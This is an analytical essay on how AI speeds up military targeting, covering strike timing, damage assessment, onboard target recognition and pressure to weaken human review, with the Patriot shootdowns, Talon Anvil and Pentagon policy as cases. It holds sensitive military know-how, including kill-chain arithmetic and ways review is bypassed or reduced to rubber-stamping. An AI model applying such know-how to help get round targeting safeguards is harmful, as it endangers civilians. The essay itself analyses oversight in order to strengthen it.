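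Software could probably learn a commander's judgments in routine cases from past decisions. An order that approves strikes in advance already does something similar without machine learning. Both methods apply an earlier judgment to a current target. If a family moved into a targeted farmhouse overnight, or ceasefire talks began that morning, someone has to recognize that the earlier decision no longer fits and have the power to stop the strike.

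## Striking the target and assessing the result

Once the commander approves the strike, a weapon still has to reach the launcher, and the time this takes depends mainly on the weapon's distance and speed. A cruise missile flying at about 880 kilometers an hour needs about 68 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometers. If analysts finish a minute sooner, the time saved equals less than 2 percent of that flight. The launcher will be gone within the hour, so the missile would arrive too late even if every earlier step were instant.

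### How far away the weapon is

The distances and speeds in this table are round assumptions.

| Weapon | Distance | Average speed | Flight time | One minute as a share of the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile from a ship | 1,000 km | 880 km/h | 68 minutes | 1.5% |
| Bomb on a patrolling jet | 150 km | 900 km/h | 10 minutes | 10% |
| Artillery shell | 40 km | 500 m/s | 80 seconds | 75% |
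| Missile from a drone overhead | 6 km | 300 m/s | 20 seconds | 300% |

The same software therefore looks far more useful in some strikes than in others. If a cruise missile replaces the jet in the invented 120-minute chain, the software cuts the whole chain from 178 minutes to 135, making it 1.3 times faster. With an armed drone already overhead, the software cuts the chain from about 80 minutes to 37, making it 2.2 times faster.

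Commanders can shorten the flight to a target by keeping aircraft near places where they expect targets to appear. If each aircraft can stay over a valley for four hours, a constant patrol takes six flights a day, whether or not a target appears. An AI program might suggest a better valley, but the patrol would still need crews and fuel.

Staff also have to keep friendly aircraft out of the weapon's path. Software can spot a conflict in seconds, but a helicopter may still need three minutes to get clear.

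The supply of weapons limits how many targets a force can strike. A warship that carries 60 missiles and fires two at each target can attack 30 targets before it has to return to port to reload. If the headquarters approves ten targets an hour, the missiles last three hours, and if it approves 20, they last 90 minutes. Faster approval gets the strikes done sooner but doesn't let the ship carry out more of them before it reloads.

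In *What is the kill chain*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that staff coordinating a fire mission by hand could need 15 to 20 minutes or more between an observer detecting the target and the first shot. The ministry says that AI shortens every step, but it gives no examples for engagement or assessment, only for finding, fixing and tracking targets and choosing weapons.

### Weapons that look for the target themselves

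The launcher may drive away while the missile is in the air. At 40 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere within 45 kilometers after a 68-minute flight, an area of about 6,500 square kilometers. If a drone sends the missile a new position two minutes before it arrives, the launcher can be at most 1.3 kilometers from that point, and the area shrinks to less than six square kilometers. (Roads would narrow both areas.)

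Software on the weapon can then search the remaining area. A camera or radar in the nose scans the ground, a program compares the detected objects with its model of a launcher, and the missile steers toward the best match. This can make up for a few minutes of movement, but not for an hour of lost tracking, because the missile would have too much ground to search.

In an older method, a drone crew points a laser at the launcher, and the missile homes in on the reflected light, even if the launcher is moving. This needs no recognition software, but the crew has to keep the launcher in view, and an enemy can jam its link to the drone. Jamming is one reason the United States wants drones that can identify a target and attack it on their own.

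Onboard recognition also means that part of the identification happens after the commander approves the strike. Suppose the search area contains the launcher and 20 ordinary trucks, and the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each truck for a launcher. The chance that it mistakes at least one is 33 percent (1 − 0.98^20). If the link still works, an operator could check the missile's picture and call off the attack, but onboard recognition is most needed when the link has failed.

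Two American projects show how far this technology had come by early 2026. Goalkeeper is a drone that launches from the side of a ship. Its developers first intended it to defend the ship, then adapted it to attack. Whiplash turns jet skis into weapons that steer themselves. Manson told Bateman that the United States tested Whiplash on the Black Sea and a rudimentary version of Goalkeeper in Ukraine. She said automatic recognition on such drones had performed poorly, partly because of bureaucratic infighting and late delivery of the algorithms, and that some companies preferred their own algorithms to Maven's. She gave no hit rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the recognition itself.

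The US military might still use imperfect recognition at sea. Manson's sources described a war in which commanders declare part of the ocean hostile and civilian ships have had time to leave. An algorithm that can detect a ship but can't tell which one might then be good enough. This would speed up engagement mostly by lowering the standard of identification. A fishing boat with a broken engine would still be in danger, and Manson noted the risk to the military's own vessels.

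The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its Avengers software identifies 70 percent of enemy military equipment in real time and analyzes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The software runs in a command system, where people can check its detections, and the ministry doesn't say how many detections are false. The 70 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a missile would identify targets on its own in its last few seconds.

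### What analysts have to find out after the strike

The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) illustrates the three parts of battle damage assessment (BDA) with a strike on a headquarters building. Joint doctrine still divides the work in much the same way.

| Part | What analysts estimate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | What the weapon broke | 40 percent of the west wing has structural damage |
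| Functional damage | What the target can still do, and how long repairs will take | Communications equipment in that wing no longer works, so nobody can command from the building |
| Target system | What the loss does to the enemy's wider network | Units at the front rely on slower links that are easier to attack |

The unit that made the strike usually starts the assessment with reports from the crew and video from the weapon. Analysts at the regional command then add other intelligence, such as intercepted signals, to judge how well the target still functions. According to the guide, first-phase reports are timed to inform operations already under way, and second-phase reports to feed into the next day's air tasking order. The guide warns that a comprehensive assessment takes too much time "even in a perfect world".

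When planners set target lists once a day, a short delay in a damage report can hold up a target for a full day. If they close the next day's list at noon, a report that arrives at 12:05 has to wait for the following day's list. If software makes every report an hour faster and reports arrive evenly around the clock, about one target in 24 gets onto an earlier list and gains a full day. The rest gain nothing, though the average saving is still an hour.

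### Trials in Korea

Assessment was a problem long before AI increased the number of targets. In *Battle Damage Assessment*, Diehl and Sloan (2005) cite the Pentagon's finding that assessment was "slow and inadequate" in the 1991 Gulf War, and report that the pace of operations overwhelmed it again in Afghanistan and Iraq. Diehl directed a Pentagon program that spent three years testing improvements, mainly in large exercises in South Korea in 2002 and 2003.

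Many of the delays they found had little to do with interpreting images. Staff took up to four hours to post damage reports on a shared website. Two computer systems used different versions of the same message format, which created a 24-hour backlog of mission reports. Results sat in several unconnected databases. Assessment staff who hadn't heard about last-minute changes could send sensors to look at targets nobody planned to strike anymore. The program's remedies included a single online database, direct links to analysts overseas and a training course on compact disc.

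A system like Maven, which already keeps targets and damage reports in one place, could plausibly remove much of this kind of delay. Trained people still have to assess the result of a strike. In August 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) listed a five-day course in combat assessment, half of which is practical exercises.

### One sensor, two jobs

The analysts also need a picture of the target after the strike, but the satellites and drones that could take it are often looking for new targets. Diehl and Sloan describe a "continuous tug-of-war" between the people who need targets for tomorrow and those who need to check the ones struck today. An armed drone can film its own strike, but if it circles for ten minutes until the smoke clears, it isn't looking for the next launcher during that time.

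Speeding up the earlier steps can make assessment slower. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a headquarters gets 600 useful images a day. It uses 400 to search for targets and 200 to check strikes, at one image per strike. With 150 strikes a day, analysts can check them all. If faster targeting raises this to 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After five days, 500 strikes are waiting, and the last in line will wait two and a half days.

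The headquarters could move 100 images a day from searching for targets to checking strikes, but it would then find fewer. More satellites would help. Israeli satellites photographed Iran more than 50,000 times during the war, or well over 1,000 times a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel took 50,000 satellite photos of Iran in Operation Roaring Lion*. One picture of an air base may also show 20 damaged buildings, but dynamic targets scattered across the countryside may each need their own.

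### A hole in the roof

Software can line up images from before and after a strike, correct for differences in light and season, mark what has changed and estimate how badly each building is damaged. People can then look at the marked buildings first.

As with detectors, a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge damage-assessment software. Suppose a force has struck 100 targets, of which 80 are destroyed and 20 still work, and the software is right 90 percent of the time about both groups. It would list 18 working targets for another strike, along with eight destroyed ones. Almost a third of the second strikes would hit targets that were already destroyed, and two working targets would be missed. A buyer should ask for both error rates, and for results on lightly damaged buildings as well as collapsed ones.

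Damage that looks light from above is especially hard to judge. The delayed fuze that can spare a nearby farmhouse lets a bomb explode inside its target, so the roof may show only a small hole while everything below it is wrecked. A bomb that failed to explode could leave a similar hole, so even a perfect comparison of the roof before and after the strike might not show which happened.

The uncertainty can last for months, as it did at Iran's nuclear complex at Natanz, which Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. CBS News' *Satellite images show Iranian sites before and after airstrikes* (2026) reports that it was still unclear how badly those strikes had damaged Iran's nuclear program when new ones hit the site in March 2026. President Trump had said the earlier strikes "obliterated" the sites, while Iran said that bombs could not destroy its technology. By late January 2026,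 satellite images showed new roofs over damaged buildings, possibly because Iran was trying to salvage material underneath. The roofs also made it harder to see activity there.

Damage can also be temporary. Many Iranian runways had craters, some of which Iran had already repaired, according to InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of BBC reporting. The BBC also saw repair work at several missile complexes, as reported in Felvidék.ma's *Több mint ötven iráni katonai objektumot ért találat a konfliktus kezdete óta* (2026). A runway that analysts correctly marked as closed could reopen within days, so somebody has to keep checking targets after they are hit.

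Outsiders had to wait months to check much of this. The satellite company Planet Labs restricted new images of Iran at the US government's request. It later restored access to about 250,000 pictures taken from March 9 onward, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. InternetUA reported the release on July 4, almost four months after the restriction began. Jeremy Binnie, an analyst at Janes, said the visible damage was consistent with American and Israeli accounts of a broad campaign. His assessment supports the claim that the strikes hit many military sites, but it doesn't show how many of those sites stopped working.

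### Striking a dead target

Suppose one missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying a target. Firing two at once raises the chance to 96 percent. Firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a failure gives the same 96 percent chance but uses an average of 1.2 missiles instead of two, which saves 800 missiles over 1,000 targets. This assumes that the assessment is always right and that the target stays put, so firing two at once may still be sensible against a launcher about to leave.

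If the damage report is late, the commander must either wait or fire a second missile that may not be needed. The US Air Force notes that several strikes may hit a target before analysts produce one report. After the Gulf War, GAO concluded that timely and accurate assessment was crucial to using expensive guided weapons efficiently. In 2004, GAO found that the military still had trouble getting such assessments and warned that this could slow advances on the ground.

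Commanders can also rely on a prediction of the damage, which is much faster. Diehl and Sloan describe a trend toward accepting computer estimates of what guided weapons have done instead of waiting for a formal report. But a prediction that 80 percent of 1,000 targets were destroyed doesn't identify the 200 that survived.

Predictions may also be too optimistic. The Pentagon and its contractors had claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but when GAO reviewed the 1991 air war, it found that the campaign had not demonstrated this. On average, aircraft dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided weapons for every target they destroyed. Guided weapons have improved greatly since then, so these averages have little bearing on a strike in 2026, but they are a good reason to test predictions against results.

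### Learning of a mistake too late

A damage report can record a success when the strike killed the wrong people. At Minab, an analyst comparing images from before and after the strike could have confirmed that the missiles hit the location listed in the target file. The mistake was in the file, which still described a school as part of a military compound. Finding the mistake required information about who was in the building, such as news reports or accounts from local people.

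The delay matters because other files may contain the same fault. Let q be the share of files with the fault, R the number of strikes a day and D the number of days before staff stop using those files. The expected number of strikes on faulty files is

q × R × D

If 1 percent of target files are faulty and staff take ten days to notice, a force making 100 strikes a day will make ten strikes based on faulty files in that time. At 300 strikes a day, it will make 30. To keep the number at ten, staff would have to notice the fault in just over three days.

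Judging from Central Command's running totals, US forces probably struck more than 4,000 targets between the day they hit the school in Minab and March 11, by which time the preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault. Staff may have started correcting files before that finding, and nobody outside knows how many other files were out of date.

The Pentagon's system for learning from civilian harm still had gaps that spring. In May its inspector general reviewed the department's plan for reducing such harm and left two recommendations unresolved because senior officials had not fully addressed them (DoW IG, 2026). A headquarters can act to protect people from the next strike before a full investigation is finished. After a credible report that it has hit a school, it can pause strikes on every target that relies on the same database and has no recent confirmation, then allow each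 strike once an analyst has checked the target.

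## Whether faster detection leads to weaker human checks

When software sends reviewers more targets than they can handle, a commander can find more reviewers, ask for fewer targets or accept less checking of each one. Many critics of military AI expect armed forces to accept less checking. Hehir (2026), who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, worries in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that machines already find targets faster than people can fully verify them. Some supporters of automation expect much the same result, but they accept it as necessary to keep up with an enemy.

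The argument has five steps:

1. Software finds possible targets faster than before.
2. Nominations reach the reviewers faster than they can clear them.
3. Commanders start to see the reviewers as the cause of the delay.
4. Commanders believe that a rival has already done away with such reviews.
5. They cut their own.

There is good evidence for the first step where the terrain suits the detector, but little public evidence for the second, though it is plausible. Hehir notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. Those targets had already passed through whatever review there was, so the count doesn't show how many files were waiting for review.

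The third step follows from Amdahl's law, since human checks take up a larger share of the total time as the other steps of the kill chain get faster. But cutting the checks may still gain little, even if their share is large.

### When cutting a review changes the result

Call the length of the whole chain T, the time a check takes c, and the time the target stays where a weapon can hit it D. Removing the check turns a miss into a hit only when

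T − c ≤ D < T

In the invented chain with new software, T is 77 minutes, of which legal review and approval take 10. Removing those two steps helps only against launchers that leave between minute 67 and minute 77. If launchers are equally likely to stay for any time from 30 to 150 minutes (also invented), the force catches 61 percent of them with both steps and 69 percent without them. Having a sensor overhead in advance would save 30 minutes and raise the share caught to 86 percent with both steps still in place.

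The extra hits also come with strikes that a lawyer or commander would have stopped. If reviewers would have refused one strike in 20, there would be three or four of these in every 69.

The result is different in a duel. Suppose two artillery batteries find each other at the same moment. The enemy fires after two minutes, while the friendly battery needs 90 seconds plus a minute for approval, so the approval step lets the enemy fire first. The Cipher Brief is referring to this sort of contest when it calls human review both a safeguard and "a structural disadvantage". Even here, a commander could approve return fire in advance for areas without civilians.

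### Seconds of warning: the Patriot in 2003

Air and missile defense is the clearest precedent for reducing the human role in a decision. A crew may have a minute or less to stop an incoming missile, so armed forces have for decades used defenses that can pick a target and fire automatically while a person supervises. War on the Rocks calls these systems the closest comparison to AI in targeting, but notes that they work only within narrow limits people set beforehand. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need.

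During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 inquiry that the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria were also too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq.

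On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains that the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. The crew received an order to ready the launchers, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. Nobody seems to have meant to fire, unlike in the first shootdown, where a person approved the machine's mistake.

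In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It noted that the batteries had perhaps millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. With a million sightings, one fatal error in every 500,000 would produce two shootdowns. The board responded to the accidents by recommending more operator involvement and control, even though speed matters so much in air defense.

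The case transfers poorly to strikes on land. A ballistic missile has a distinctive speed and path, and there are usually few civilian aircraft in the sky over a war. A launcher on the ground may have trucks, sheds and a farmhouse around it. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that are supposed to identify them, but the people in the farmhouse have nothing similar. The risks of waiting also differ. A Patriot crew that hesitates may lose the base it is defending, whereas staff who let a launcher go can often look for it again, though it may fire first. The Patriot's errors occurred in air defence, where targets are easier to identify, which is a reason to be wary of automatic firing at targets on land.

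### What is known about rivals

American officials often say that enemies will force the United States to automate. General Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early work for Ukraine, told Manson, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." President Trump similarly wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gave no example.

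There is little public evidence about whether China or Russia is weakening human checks. Kraus recounts that Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, and the official answered that it is very hard to know what is in an enemy's mind. There is somewhat more evidence about Russia. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia sent into Ukraine in February 2025 and that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. That claim comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is well placed to examine captured drones but works for one side in the war. Even if the claim is right, the V2U was built to work under jamming, and its use doesn't show that Russian headquarters have stopped approving their other strikes.

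This uncertainty can be dangerous because if two countries each assume that the other has dropped its checks, both may drop their own, even though neither had done so at the start. Better intelligence about how a rival approves strikes could therefore matter as much as faster software.

War on the Rocks accepts that Western forces need to match their rivals' capabilities, but argues that restraint is an advantage because it holds alliances together and maintains support at home. That advantage would be hard to measure, but an ally that lost confidence in American targeting could refuse the use of a base, which would cause far longer delays than legal review does.

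### Four responses to a backlog

Even if all this pressure is real, a headquarters with too many nominations has at least four options, and cutting the review is only one of them.

| Response | What happens to a target file | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the check | It goes to strike without a reviewer | No reviewer's name, or more strikes in a category that needs no review |
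| Keep the check in name but shorten it | Someone approves it after a glance | Less time per file, fewer rejections, and reasons copied from the software |
| Move the check earlier by setting limits in advance | Staff compare it with a standing order | A reference to the order, a log of exceptions, and regular updates to the order |
| Add reviewers and tools | Someone examines it with more help | Reviewers' hours that grow with the nominations, and about as much time per file as before |

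The second response will be the hardest for outsiders to detect, because every file still carries a name and a signature. The rejection rate helps, but it can fall either because the software has improved or because reviewers are catching fewer mistakes. Suppose reviewers used to receive 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, and rejected 70 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, for a rejection rate of 7 percent. A year later, they reject 2.1 percent of another 1,000 nominations. If the software has improved so that only 30 are wrong, and reviewers still catch 70 percent of those, or 21, then nine mistakes get through. If 100 are still wrong and hurried reviewers catch only 21, then 79 get through.

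Test files with known mistakes would separate these two cases, since the careful reviewers would catch 70 percent of the mistakes and the hurried ones 21 percent. Inspectors should also look at the time spent per file, both the average and the spread. Reviewers who spend ten seconds on most files and twenty minutes on a few may be using their time well. If they spend ten seconds on every file, including those for targets near a hospital, they are not reviewing the files properly.

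A reviewer's written reasons are worth keeping, though a language model can now produce thousands of plausible ones. An inspector could look for facts the reviewer found independently, such as details from a newer image or a phone call to someone near the target.

Inspectors can do little of this if the force hasn't recorded where it used AI. In CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella discuss an American airstrike in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that AI had helped with the targeting, but the military has since said it has "no way of knowing" which individual strikes relied on AI. Without that information, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

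As a partial remedy for autonomous weapons, a Senate committee has proposed rules that would require developers to let human operators supervise and stop the weapons. The rules would also require records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Similar rules for decision-support systems would be more relevant to the strikes in Iran, where people approved targets that software had helped to prepare.

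### What Washington has changed since 2025

The United States has weakened or reorganized several checks since 2025, so it is a useful test of the pressure argument. Officials have openly cited speed as a reason for shortening reviews of software and weapons before use. They have mostly given other reasons for the changes closest to approving strikes.

#### Lawyers, civilian harm and rules of engagement

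In February 2025, a year before the war in Iran, Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He complained of obstruction, telling reporters that he didn't want them to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". These generals ran their services' legal branches and didn't clear individual strikes. Their dismissals could still have made other lawyers less willing to object to strikes, but that is very hard to measure from outside.

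According to CNA, the Trump administration has also dismantled almost all of the system for avoiding civilian casualties that the military spent more than a decade building. Part of it still existed on paper in May 2026, when the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the plan for reducing civilian harm. A plan without enough people to carry it out is close to the second response in the table. The academics don't give an official reason for the cuts, but they quote Hegseth's demand for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

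Hegseth loosened the rules of engagement too. According to CBS News, in early 2025 he gave commanders more freedom to approve airstrikes and raids outside conventional war zones and widened the range of people they could target. Letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes saves time, as it would have in Afghanistan in 2001. But in a speech to US generals that September, he presented his approach as a way to free soldiers from restrictions, and attacked "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

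Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because an official who wanted faster strikes might prefer to talk about lethality. The best public evidence that hurry weakened a check on actual strikes comes from anonymous sources, who say commanders approved targets before Minab for "expediency", despite warnings about old records.

#### The January strategy

In Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) is far more explicit about speed, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy is mainly about adopting technology, though critics quote this sentence as though it were about strikes. The memo sets a goal of giving troops new AI models within 30 days of their public release and orders officials to measure how quickly projects progress.

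The memo launches Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but doesn't mention the approval of strikes. It requires measurements of "operational cycle time" for this and six other projects. If nobody reports the error rate as well, program leaders who have to report cycle time every month have an incentive to save time wherever they can, including in human review.

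The strategy also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". Defense One also counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers. The strategy's list doesn't name ethics, though officials may apply it that way. The strategy's section on "responsible AI" opposes both social ideology in models and limits on how the military may use them.

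Less testing could have a large effect on strikes even if the military keeps all its lawyers. If developers skip a trial in the jungle, the detector may send reviewers hundreds of false alarms in the next war, leaving them less time to check each file.

#### An office with three people

The Pentagon already had an office for checking how it uses AI, the Responsible AI Division. By February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarizes an October GAO report. By April, 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

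GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including ones that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

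This check seems to survive mainly in name, and speed only partly explains why. The office's working council stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth arrived, and didn't meet again until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap on other work, such as writing guidance on generative AI.

#### Drones and deadlines

Hegseth gave speed as the reason for his September 28, 2026 memo on defenses against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a new counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders must treat delay as a risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The department said the memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued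 a "corrected copy" in November, apparently of this memo, so some details may have changed.

A ten-day limit on reviewing a weapon design is very different from a ten-second limit on approving a strike, and drones give their targets little warning. But requiring a signed explanation only for refusals makes approval the easier choice for a tired reviewer. Requiring one for approvals too would remove that bias and give inspectors a better record, though it would take longer.

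Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Korea Times, 2026). Here too, by "process" he mostly meant procurement. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the command as an answer to an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. The command was still taking shape two months later, when an internal memo set deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

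#### The targeting doctrine and the directive

The new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it, comes closest to the pressure argument. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine's chapter on the future anticipates a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

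This passage links speed and rivals to a smaller human role, which matches the argument's prediction. But it is a forecast and doesn't give commanders permission to drop a review now. The same edition also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and has new material on reducing civilian harm.

Directive 3000.09, which sets the rules for autonomous weapons, requires in its 2023 text that they be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security reports that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).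 The directive also lets the deputy defense secretary waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive has a larger gap on hurried approvals. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, the more restrained category, if the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An officer who accepts a target from Maven after three seconds has presumably selected it, so the missile still counts as semi-autonomous.

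NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

#### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about who sets the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The January strategy, written before the dispute became public in February, calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and for contracts that permit "any lawful use".

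Trump's June memorandum extended this approach by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The stated concern, that a supplier could cut off forces in the middle of a war, is reasonable for any army, whatever one thinks of the limits Anthropic wanted.

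Speed seems to have been a secondary issue. Anthropic's condition would have blocked a future system that strikes without a person's approval, but it wouldn't have slowed strikes that a person was going to approve anyway. A contract that bars such a system sets a limit in advance, but the limit comes from a private company that voters can't remove. An elected government could write the same limit into law. Kraus reports that other companies, including Google, were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. By October 1, a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic, according to C4ISRNET.

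#### What officials promise

Officials say people will continue to make the decisions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision" while connecting a network of AI agents for commanders. Trump's memorandum keeps commanders accountable for the lawful use of AI.

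These promises are valuable, and according to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military doesn't currently authorize fully autonomous weapons for attack. But the promises cover who decides, and none of them sets a minimum amount of evidence or time for the decision. An officer who accepted 80 targets an hour without opening any files would still count as a human in the loop.

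### Talon Anvil

People also found ways around the checks before AI could have been the cause. From 2014 to 2019, a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil directed much of the bombing of Islamic State in Syria. According to a New York Times investigation in December 2021, the cell routinely avoided rules that protected civilians. Planned attacks required time-consuming checks. Self-defense strikes required far fewer, so the cell described many strikes as self-defense, even when the fighters it attacked were nowhere near the front line.

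Some pilots refused to drop bombs on questionable targets in crowded areas. Members of the cell sometimes turned drone cameras away just before a missile hit, so there was no video of the result. An Air Force officer told the newspaper that by late 2018, the task force behind the cell was claiming self-defense for about 80 percent of its airstrikes.

Talon Anvil is strong evidence that checks can fail without AI. It is a weaker defense of AI, because the cell was under pressure to strike quickly in support of allies on the ground, and faster detection would increase that pressure. The tests above could also have missed the problem, since rejection rates and review times for planned attacks could have looked excellent while most strikes bypassed the review. An inspector should therefore count the strikes in each category and ask why a category with fewer checks is growing.

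### Software that argues against the strike

AI might also improve the checks. The new targeting doctrine suggests using it to compare data from several sensors and confirm a report. Targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public websites such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. The school at Minab was in public business listings, so such a check could plausibly have flagged it.

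Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, AI for drone video might have spotted the child in the courtyard, but not the mistake about the water containers. Supporters sometimes claim more than this. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed would have lived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the software.

War on the Rocks proposes an automatic critic, a "live red team" for every recommendation. This critic would have to be independent of the software that proposed the target. Suppose it normally catches 60 of every 100 mistakes. If half of the mistakes come from an outdated database that both programs use, it will probably miss all of those and catch only 30. A program that only reread the file would have found nothing wrong with the entry for Minab.

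The same article warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander ever sees. A red team can challenge a bad target on the list, but it can't easily restore a better option that another program has already removed. The article also argues that the software's reasoning should remain open to audit. After Kabul, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed, but they couldn't do the same for a nomination that nobody can trace.

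The usual rejoinder is that questioning the machine uses up the time it saved. Whether it does depends on how often the tool objects. Let S be the minutes the software saves on a target, a the average number of objections per target and r the minutes a person needs to deal with each. Then

time left over = S − a × r

In the invented chain, the software saved 43 minutes. If the tool flags a problem with two targets in five and each problem takes half an hour to check, the checks add an average of 12 minutes per target, leaving 31 minutes of the saving. If it flags three problems with every target and each takes 15 minutes, the checks add 45 minutes, and the chain is slower than it was without the software. Missile defense leaves no spare minutes, so people have to question the settings before the attack begins.

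A single target can also take longer than the average. If an objection takes half an hour to answer, the process takes 107 minutes instead of 77, and the launcher may drive away in the meantime. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand whether a strike goes ahead when nobody has had time to answer an objection. If it goes ahead by default, the tool will have the least effect when staff are busiest. If it waits, some launchers will escape, and commanders will have to justify that to the people the launchers fire at.
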